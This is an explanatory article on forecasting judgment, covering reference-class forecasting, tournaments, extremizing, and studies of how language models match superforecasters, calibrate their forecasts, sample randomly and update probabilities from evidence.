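Hurricane forecasters can calculate from physics and check their results against a steady supply of storms. Someone forecasting an election, a war or the opening date of a railway usually has no reliable mechanism to calculate from and few close precedents. Much of the evidence on judgment in such cases comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people or AI systems give probabilities for future events and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known.

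### Inside and outside views

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school course about decision-making. He asked everyone to write down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average. The team kept going anyway and finished eight years later.

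The first estimates were based on the inside view, or the details of the case, such as the chapters still to write. The expert's second estimate used the outside view, which starts from the base rate in similar cases. He already knew that history when he made his first estimate, but it was as optimistic as everyone else's.

In 1979, Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a way to combine the two. Find the average outcome in a class of similar cases, make an intuitive estimate from the details, and then move the estimate toward the average:

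forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average).

Here r is the correlation between inside-view estimates, which are based on a project's details, and outcomes. If similar projects took 12 months on average, the inside-view estimate is 6 months, and r is 0.4, the forecast is 12 + 0.4 × (6 − 12) = 9.6 months. The weight on the inside view therefore depends on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes in the past, and measuring that requires a record.

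The formula assumes that estimates are right on average, but plans are usually too optimistic. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took about 55. Even their worst-case predictions averaged only 49 days.

Inside views resemble mechanistic probabilities because both start from an account of how the outcome will happen. But the curriculum team had never tested its account, so its failure is no reason to distrust the probability calculated for a die that has been tested.

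Reference class forecasting applies the outside view to large projects. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Rail projects cost 45% more than planned on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. In 2004 the British government based a rule on figures like these. Under it, a rail planner who accepts a 50% chance of going over budget adds 40% to the estimate, and one who accepts only a 20% chance adds 57%. For a proposed tram line in Edinburgh estimated at £255 million, the rule gave totals of £357 million and £400 million.

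Applying the 40% uplift is a form of recalibration, since Flyvbjerg's data record past estimates and how they turned out. The curriculum expert's figures were only a base rate, because they covered other teams' results but not their predictions. If planners start padding their estimates, the uplift will correct for the same optimism twice, while the base rate for finished projects will be as good as before. Both methods also face the reference class problem, since someone has to decide whether a tram is more like a railway or a road.

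### The Good Judgment Project

Tournaments on world events grew out of doubts about experts. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock began collecting their forecasts and reported in 2005 that most did little better than chance.

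From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament to find better forecasting methods. Five university-based teams forecast events such as elections, treaties and military clashes. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. By their account, it beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which the agency dropped the other teams.

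In the first year, the project randomly assigned more than 2,000 volunteers to different kinds of training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The training took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to look for base rates and average several estimates. At the end of each year, the project named the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams of their own.

| Change | Reported gain in accuracy | Who received it |
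|---|---|---|
| Training | 6% to 11% in each of four years | Randomly chosen forecasters |
| Working in a team | 23% in the first year | Randomly chosen forecasters |
| Joining a team of superforecasters | 50% from one year to the next | Those with the best scores |

The first two figures are good evidence that training and teamwork helped. The third is harder to interpret because superforecasters gained better teammates and a flattering title at the same time. Still, their success was partly due to skill. If it had been only luck, the top 2% would have dropped back to average the next year, but about 70% of them kept their status. People can therefore use forecasters' records to decide whom to listen to, even when nobody uses those records to adjust a probability.

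Ville Satopää and colleagues later estimated that about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from smaller random errors in their judgments. The rest came in roughly equal parts from less bias and better information. A calibration curve can correct a steady bias but not random errors.

Newspapers reported that the project's best amateurs beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) traces this to an unpublished study that found a 35% difference but used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than the analysts'. With comparable methods, the amateurs led by 10%, which was not statistically significant.

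### Why extremizing works

One of the better methods is extremizing, which pushes an average of several forecasts away from 50%. The usual formula is

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where p is the average and a is greater than 1. It raises the odds to the power a, so it is Platt scaling with a slope above 1 and no intercept.

To see why this helps, suppose an event starts at even odds and ten forecasters each hold one clue in its favor. Each clue is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the event will happen as if it won't, so each forecaster says 0.6, and so does the average. If the clues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, and someone who knew all ten would say 0.98. If all ten forecasters had instead read the same newspaper article, they would share a single clue and 0.6 would be right. The exponent a acts as the effective number of independent clues. Real crowds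 are somewhere in between, and an exponent of 2.5 would turn 0.6 into 0.73.

Jonathan Baron and colleagues at the project described a second reason in 2014. Probabilities can't go above 1, so random errors in a high forecast have more room to pull it down than to push it up. Suppose the right probability is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and two forecasters miss those odds by a factor of nine in opposite directions, giving 0.50 and 0.988. Their forecasts average 0.74, even though their errors in the odds cancel. Averaging log-odds avoids this problem but not the problem of separate clues.

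Teams that share what they know should need less extremizing. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that extremizing helped ordinary teams a great deal and teams of superforecasters much less.

A 2017 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues measured the gain in practice, using 261 of the tournament's questions and more than 2,400 forecasters. The plain average of forecasters' probabilities was less accurate than a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. The researchers then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and extremized the result by moving it closer to 0 or 1. With all three adjustments, the average was more accurate than the market.

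The formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is right only if everyone would start at 50% without their clues. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and five forecasters with separate clues each raise it to 15%. Combining their evidence gives 53%, but the formula with an exponent of 2.5 gives 1.3%, which moves the forecast in the wrong direction. A better version would push away from the base rate.

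Extremizing makes a forecast worse when the forecasters already know the exact chance. If ten assistants correctly count the five-card hands, they will all say 0.341. Combining their answers adds no information, because each has counted the same deck. The formula would turn their 0.341 into 0.16 and raise the expected Brier score from 0.225 to 0.257, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 0.5 every time. Before extremizing, a designer therefore needs to know whether forecasts are moderate because each forecaster has only part of the evidence or because the event is that uncertain.

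### Bridge players

Card games are one of the few settings where researchers have measured human calibration and the players can calculate some of the odds. In bridge, players bid for a contract, which is a promise to win a certain number of the 13 rounds, and then play the hand. In a 1987 study, the psychologist Gideon Keren asked bridge players, after the bidding but before the play, for the probability that the final contract would succeed. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

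Good players know many of the chances by heart. If the opponents hold five cards of a suit between them, the cards will split three and two 68% of the time, assuming a thorough shuffle and no other information. But the players in the study could see only their own cards, so they also had to infer the other hands from the bidding and judge how well everyone would play, and no calculation gives those probabilities. Experience can help, because players learn within minutes whether each contract succeeded and face a similar question in the next deal.

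Keren's experts therefore had both a mechanism and a long record, so we can't tell which one made them well calibrated. Only a case where the two disagree could show that. Suppose a club shuffles badly, and five missing cards split three and two 75% of the time. A regular there should trust experience and use 75%. At a tournament where a computer deals the cards, the same player should set that record aside and use 68%, the probability for a random deal.

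### Language models against superforecasters

The main comparison between AI systems and the best human forecasters is ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and "dataset" questions come from time series such as stock prices.

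When ForecastBench began in 2024, superforecasters were clearly ahead. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the public, and about 0.122 for the best models, even when the models could see the crowd's forecast on market questions. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

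"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal". The test for Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, and those for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind gave 0.14 to 0.16, so the data are consistent with equal skill but also with a modest gap. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the superforecasters and the latest models have no questions in common. The comparison therefore relies on adjusting scores for the difficulty of the questions. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

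Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair given how much teams helped in the original project. *Not So Fast* also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A model that copies a good price will score well without adding anything. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked for this in August and found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had beaten it by more than luck could explain in so many comparisons.

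A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so choosing bots by their records mattered more than having a large crowd.

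ForecastBench ranks systems by a form of Brier score, which combines calibration and resolution. A system could match superforecasters by being better calibrated but worse at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, or the reverse. The ranking doesn't show which of these is true, or whether correcting the system's forecasts based on its past results would help. Other 2026 studies have looked at these questions separately.

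### The 2026 World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports forecasts by four AI systems for all 104 matches of the tournament. About a day before each match, each system searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so they run from 0 to 2. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a system gave its top pick and how often such picks were right.

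| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Top pick right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.469 | not reported | 68% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.471 | 0.097 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.116 | 66% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.473 | 0.111 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 0.068 | 65% |

Gemini had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score, so the best-calibrated system was not the best at telling likely results from unlikely ones. None of the systems beat the market. They had little chance to, because their probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, and all four made the same top pick in 92% of matches.

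The differences between the systems are too small to mean much. With only 104 matches to sort into groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a calibration error of roughly 0.08 by chance. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a Brier score advantage of 0.02 over a market takes about 350 yes-or-no questions.

All four systems were underconfident; their top picks won more often than they predicted. The market's prices were underconfident too. Teams priced at about 62% won 78% of the time, probably because this World Cup had few upsets. Since the systems nearly always agreed, their four records give little more evidence than one would. The results are therefore weak evidence for extremizing. Ding and colleagues didn't test a correction. One fitted to these matches would raise the forecast probability for every moderate favorite, and it might well make the forecasts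 worse at the next tournament.

The systems also placed imaginary bets. Claude cited the market in every forecast but put 58% of its bets on something other than the market's favorite, and those bets lost 24% of the money staked. ChatGPT and Gemini also lost money when they bet against the favorite. Grok made a profit that way on only five bets. Betting $100 on the favorite in every match would have made $1,041. A system that overrides a market price should first have evidence that its earlier departures from the price paid off.

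### Correcting forecasts by past results

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested several ways of correcting forecasts. They collected 11,355 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, fitted the corrections on earlier questions and tested them on 1,614 that closed later. They measured how well forecasts separated likely from unlikely events using the AUC, which is the probability that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model.

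| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.724 |
| After the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |

Platt scaling removed two thirds of the calibration error but left the AUC unchanged because it never changes the order of the forecasts. The human crowd was less well calibrated than the corrected model, but its Brier score was less than half as large because it was much better at telling which events would happen. Part of that advantage probably came from news that people could follow while a question was open.

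Dai and colleagues' Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator uses a small language model that reads the question and the first model's forecast, then produces a mixture of beta distributions for the event's probability. The mean of the mixture is the corrected forecast, and a wider spread indicates less evidence behind it. Outcomes alone can't determine the spread, because a beta distribution with a = 30 and b = 20 has the same mean, 0.6, as the wider one with a = 3 and b = 2. The researchers therefore also trained the spread to match how much human forecasters disagreed or how much a market's price had moved. The resulting spread predicted which forecasts would be wrong better than the confidence the first model stated in words.

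The calibrator reads the question, so it can correct two forecasts of 0.8 differently, which is how it improved the AUC. When the researchers withheld Claude's forecast, the calibrator scored 0.140, slightly better than Claude's uncorrected 0.146. But its AUC was 0.650, lower than Claude's 0.723. So a small model trained on past outcomes gave better probabilities overall but ranked the events less well than the larger model, and using both was better than using either alone.

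The simpler corrections failed when the researchers applied them to new kinds of questions, a set of 3,208 from another market, Kalshi. For forecasts by the model Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling raised the calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148 and the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251. The new calibrator lowered them to 0.059 and 0.228. The model's forecasts were on the right side of 50% only 60% of the time, compared with 80% on the original set, so the Kalshi questions were evidently harder or more evenly balanced. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration on unfamiliar kinds of data among the problems future work has to solve.

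Models without current information contribute much less. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On events after their training, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, while always stating the base rate would have scored 0.216. In Murphy's decomposition, this means their resolution exceeded their calibration penalty by only 0.024 to 0.033. Scores also varied by topic, and on the same 34 geopolitical questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 while the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. Li and colleagues didn't test a correction or compare the models with market prices.

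### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked how well they and others had predicted AI progress over the past 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, while AI experts did better but still expected too little.

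| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, more optimistic than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI can do tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026 |
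| AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | The median AI researcher in a 2024 survey | September 2026 |

The last row shows that expertise in AI did not guarantee accurate forecasts either. Only company leaders were usually too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months, which is a rough calibration curve for their forecasts.

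Todd attributes the misses to the choice of past cases. Progress sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's own forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Staying close to the base rate usually works in geopolitics, because most of the wars and coups that people ask about don't happen. The same habit may have made superforecasters less accurate when the trend was changing.

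The misses are correlated, though, because test scores, revenue and task lengths all depend on how fast the models improve. Eighteen months of bad forecasts may therefore amount to one large surprise. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic growth. Given this evidence, we shouldn't assume that a good geopolitical record carries over to AI, but there is too little of it to measure how large a correction superforecasters need.

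Even a large forecasting record can hide bias in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI forecasters' records have the same gap. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how much worse they do on other kinds, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

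### Events without a known chance

Before Brazil played Norway at the World Cup, one AI system gave Brazil a 55% chance of winning. Norway won 2–1. As with nearly all tournament questions, the result doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, and nobody can repeat the event to find the right probability.

A tournament score means little by itself. The Metaculus Journal's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* describes an oracle with a Brier score of 0.085. A forecaster who knew the true chance of every event would get the same score if each chance were 90.6% or 9.4%, because 0.906 × 0.094 = 0.085. So the oracle's questions must have been fairly easy, but the score doesn't show whether it forecast them perfectly or did a mediocre job on even easier ones. Organizers therefore compare forecasters with each other, with the base rate or with a market price.

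Those comparisons help in choosing between one person's judgment and a crowd's, or between a stated probability and a corrected one. They help much less in deciding when a calibration record should override a mechanistic probability, because hardly any of the questions have a tested mechanism. Organizers could add some that do, such as lottery draws, computer-dealt hands and rolls of a tested die, without telling forecasters which answers would be checked against a known chance. The results would show whether a correction learned from political questions worsens forecasts that were already right.

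## How language models handle known chances

Researchers have tested language models on many tasks where the correct probability is known, involving coins, dice, marbles and stated distributions. The models can usually state the correct probability, but they are much worse at producing outcomes that match it, and many misjudge how much new evidence should change it.

### Three readings of one probability

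A language model writes text in small units called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If a user asks it to flip a coin, an evaluator can therefore read its probability of heads in three ways. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) reports results for GPT-4.1, released that year.

| Reading | How to get it | Result for a coin |
|---|---|---|
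| Stated chance | Ask for the chance of heads | 50% |
| Token probability | Look up the probability of the token "heads" in the reply | above 99.8% |
| Sampled frequency | Repeat the request and count | 10 heads in 10 flips |

A language model asked for the chance that a fair coin lands heads is answering a question of fact, and plenty of training text gives the answer as one half. The probability the model assigns to "heads" as its next word when predicting a flip measures what it is likely to write. Ordinary training doesn't force the two probabilities to agree.

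The second and third readings agree only if the outcome is a single token, the model answers at once, and the software draws tokens at a temperature of 1. A temperature of T raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 at a temperature of 2 and 81 to 1 at 0.5. If the model reasons first, it may settle on tails before it answers, and the token "tails" then gets a probability near 1 in the final answer. An evaluator who looks only at that last step will find near-certainty even if the reasoning leads to heads half the time.

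The form of the answer also affects a model's probabilities. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 365 questions with exact known answers. Its probabilities were off by 0.08 on average when it judged a statement directly, but by 0.24 when it had to choose between "True" and "False". Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found a similar gap on text classification questions. Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.29 on average when they were read from the first token, and by 0.12 when the model wrote them out.

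A token probability of 99.9% for "heads" is the probability the model assigns to writing "heads" next, not the chance that a coin will land heads. It also doesn't measure whether the reply is acceptable, since "tails" would have been just as good.

### "Heads" and "4" every time

Toney-Wails and Wails gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten requests, such as rolling a die, picking a card and spinning a roulette wheel. They sent each request five times unchanged and five times with a phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. Every reply was a possible outcome, though DeepSeek sometimes left out part of it, such as the color of a roulette pocket. But both models answered "heads" all ten times they were asked to flip a coin and "4" all ten times they were asked to roll a die.

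Asking the models to be fair helped little. GPT-4.1's probability for "4" fell from 0.96 to 0.92, when it should have been 0.17. DeepSeek's probability for its chosen card, usually the seven of hearts, rose from 0.6 to 0.99. When the researchers asked about the chances directly, both models described the right distributions.

Five replies per request is a very small sample, but it is enough to detect extreme bias. A fair die would show ten 4s in a row about once in 60 million tries. The sample is too small to measure the bias where the replies varied, as they did for roulette. DeepSeek's die results also show that the second and third readings can differ. Its average probability for "4" on the plain request was about 0.3, and five independent draws at that probability would all be 4s less than 1% of the time, so the reported probability probably did not determine the replies.

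An earlier study, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), found the same problem. In one example, someone draws a marble from a bag with 98 blue and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, although the chance is just over 50%.

GPT-4o was right to say "red" every time if it was making its best guess at the color, because red was slightly more likely. But guessing the more likely color can't explain the other biases Lovering and colleagues found. GPT-4o-mini often chose whichever color came first in the question, regardless of the numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B favored the second.

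A model asked for a random draw should not always give the most likely answer, as it might when asked for its best guess. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When they asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of replies, and when they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

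Raising the temperature doesn't help much. On some of these tasks, GPT-4o's preferred token had odds of about a million to one over the runner-up. Reducing those odds to 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

Newer models have the same fault. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions. When each sample came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 failed on every distribution. Asking for many samples in one reply raised the median pass rate to only 7%.

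*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) shows why failing to choose at random can be dangerous. Gemini models were told to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. If a guard does this perfectly, an attacker who studies its choices succeeds 75% of the time. In 1,024 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time, B 30%, and A and D almost never. An attacker who noticed this could choose D and succeed 99.9% of the time.

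Suppose a game app lets a language model "roll" a die by writing down a number. There is no physical die, so a cube's symmetry gives no reason to expect a 4 one time in six. The model generates the number, so a log of its past rolls is a far better guide to the next one. The chance it reports to the player may well be 1/6, which would be correct for a real die.

### What training does to the probabilities

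Much of the bias comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of one model, OLMo 3 7B, for a random digit. The version trained to reason gave "3" a probability of 69%. The base version gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%, much closer to the 10% of a uniform choice.

Jang and colleagues tracked the change with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't overlap. For OLMo 2, the average distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 before instruction training and rose at each of the three later stages, reaching 0.44. More training on ordinary text and code didn't have this effect on another model, Qwen2.5. The average distance was 0.20 for the base model, 0.17 for the coding version and 0.54 for the assistant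 version.

GPT-4o could still describe a distribution much more accurately than it could sample from one. Across five tasks, its samples averaged a distance of at least 0.43 from the target under each of eight prompts, including ones that warned it of its bias or told it to reason step by step. When it wrote out the probabilities instead, the distance was 0.03.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tried to restore the models' sampling ability through training. They compared two methods of fine-tuning 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a named distribution.

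The soft-target method trains the model on the probability each next token should have. For example, the possible answers might be 10, 12 and 20, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the model writes one digit at a time, the first digit should be 1 or 2 with probability 0.5 each. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. The hard-target method draws answers from the distribution and trains the model to write them, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Each example carries less information, so this method used about ten times as many training steps.

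Both methods reduced the sampling error by a median factor of two to four, including on 12 kinds of distribution left out of training. This error is the average distance the samples would have to move to match the target. The training also made models' answers more varied when they were asked for things like a random city or animal, although results differed widely between models. The last two columns of this table show scores from short tests of general ability.

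| Model | Distinct answers, before | Distinct answers, soft-target | General score, before | General score, soft-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 49% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6% | 40% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 73% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36% | 19% | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The clearest harm was to arithmetic, where scores fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short, direct answers makes models reason less. For an assistant that has to calculate chances, this loss outweighs the benefit. When someone can write the distribution down, a random number generator is also exact and takes less computation, as the researchers acknowledge. Their method is more useful for requests such as "name a random city", where nobody wants to list every valid answer first.

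### How many observations is a belief worth?

If the evidence may change, a model needs to update a chance correctly as well as state it. Ten heads in a row should shift an estimate of 1/2 far more for the magician's coin than for the tested one. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make this distinction. The study distinguishes what a model currently predicts from how firmly it holds that prediction, and it expresses the firmness, or weight, as an equivalent number of tosses.

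They told a model that a coin had an unknown chance of heads. They then gave it either a record, which listed up to 64 tosses one by one, or a summary, which gave only the number of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two alike. Next came 16 more tosses, with either 25% or 75% heads, and the model gave a new estimate. The researchers fitted the estimates with

estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

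and calculated the weight as 16 × a/S.

For an ideal observer who starts out treating every bias as equally likely and sees 64 tosses, then 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82. The weight is 16 × a/S = 64, which matches the number of tosses in the first batch. Because the weight depends on the ratio of a to S, a model that pulls all its estimates toward 50% can still get the weight right.

One study asked nine models with downloadable weights, from 8 to 397 billion parameters, for an estimate without any reasoning. Depending on the model, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 when it saw the record and as 9 to 151 when it saw the summary. The results also depended on the wording of the question. One version asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, and another asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads.

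| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Suppose the 64 tosses included 32 heads, and 12 of the next 16 are heads. An ideal observer raises its estimate of the chance of heads from 0.50 to 0.55. An observer who gives the 64 tosses the weight of 9 moves to 0.65, and one who gives them the weight of 151 moves to 0.52. All three started at 0.50, so an evaluator who checked only their first estimates would have missed the difference.

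The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The three smallest models barely used the number of tosses in a summary. When that number rose from 8 to 64, the weight they gave the summary rose by a factor of at most 3.5, and in some cases it fell.

A model's token probabilities and its stated estimates can respond differently depending on how it receives the evidence. When the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses rose from 25% to 75%, Llama-3.1-8B's token probability for heads on the next toss rose by 37 percentage points, but its stated estimate for the next 100 tosses rose by only one point. When a source instead told the model the coin's chance of heads, an increase from 25% to 75% moved the stated estimate by nearly 50 points and left the token probability almost unchanged. The two measures were closer together in larger models.

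Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep no running count of their evidence and have to recover it from the text each time they answer. That would explain why reasoning helped so much. When three models were allowed to reason before answering, nearly all the written reasoning added the old and new counts together and divided. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in both forms.

The models' remaining weakness was counting. When they saw a record of 64 tosses, 64% to 79% of their answers matched the true counts, compared with 94% to 99% when they saw a summary. A model that miscounted usually used the wrong count in its answer. One wrote 26 heads instead of 27, so it answered 41% instead of 42%. An error of that size hardly matters, but working from the record also took more than twice as much text as working from the summary.

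*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same weakness in older and mostly smaller models. The better models estimated probabilities accurately when given the frequency of each outcome, but when given the raw observations they made more counting errors as the list grew longer.

Some newer models get the weight right. Li and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2026, asking for a number with no explanation. Whether the 64 tosses were given as a record or a summary, Gemini 4 Argon counted them as 58 to 64 and Claude Opus 5.5 as 66. GPT-6 Sol counted them as 67 to 72 in a record but only 39 to 49 in a summary. Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, and outsiders can't tell what the other two compute before they reply, so these results don't show that the newer models can do without counting. All the tests used a single coin, and real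 evidence is usually messier.

### A probability from a source with a track record

In another version, the model saw no earlier tosses. It read that a source put the probability of heads at, for example, 0.75, and that checks had found the source's earlier reports accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. An assistant is in a similar position when it receives a mechanistic probability and a record of how often such probabilities have been right.

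The right response depends on what an inaccurate report means. Li and colleagues assume that it tells us nothing, which leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. With the 95% source, the starting estimate is then

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.74.

With the 55% source it is 0.64. Getting only 4 heads in the next 16 tosses would be so unlikely if the chance were 0.75 that an ideal observer would almost entirely disregard the report and estimate 0.28, whichever source it came from. If 12 of the 16 were heads, the observer would estimate about 0.75 in both cases.

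This table shows how strongly three models' estimates for the next 100 tosses followed the reported figure, before and after the 16 tosses. A model that repeated the report would score 100% in the first two columns. The last two columns show how much of the report's initial influence remained, averaged over tosses that supported the report and tosses that went against it. The bottom row comes from the researchers' formula.

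| | At first, 95% source | At first, 55% source | Remaining, 95% source | Remaining, 55% source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 82% | 83% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 100% | 88% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88% | 74% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Ideal observer | 95% | 55% | 7% | 8% |

Every model trusted the poor source too much at first and held on to both reports too long. Li and colleagues single out Qwen3-32B as the only one of six models that both discounted the poor source from the start and dropped its figure more readily later. It was still far from the ideal. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, ignored both the track record and the new tosses. When asked about the next toss instead of the next 100, it did revise the reported figure, giving it the weight of 54 observations.

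Reasoning made the models give up the report more easily, but they used the track record differently. Qwen3.8-27B most often used only the tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right, as the ideal observer does. Qwen3.5-122B used only the tosses about as often as it averaged them with the reported figure, using the source's accuracy as the weight. That average is wrong when the tosses contradict the report, because it still leaves the source's credibility at 95%.

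The problem is partly due to the instructions, which omit how far off an inaccurate report tends to be. Without that information, a track record can't determine an answer. This is like not knowing the risk when a safety calculation is wrong.

The three commercial models treated a reported figure as worth only 0.7 to 2.1 observations. The ideal observer's weight in these tests is also only about one, so the models' low weights don't necessarily mean they were too dismissive. An observer who drops a report as soon as the evidence contradicts it will give it a low weight on average, even if the source is good.

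When the prompt told the three commercial models to assume a certain probability instead of attributing it to a source, none of them changed its estimate. Developers can therefore choose when to hold an estimate fixed. An instruction to use 1/6 is reasonable for a die that a laboratory has tested thoroughly, but a similar instruction for a probability from an unverified model of a pump would stop the assistant from learning from pump failures.

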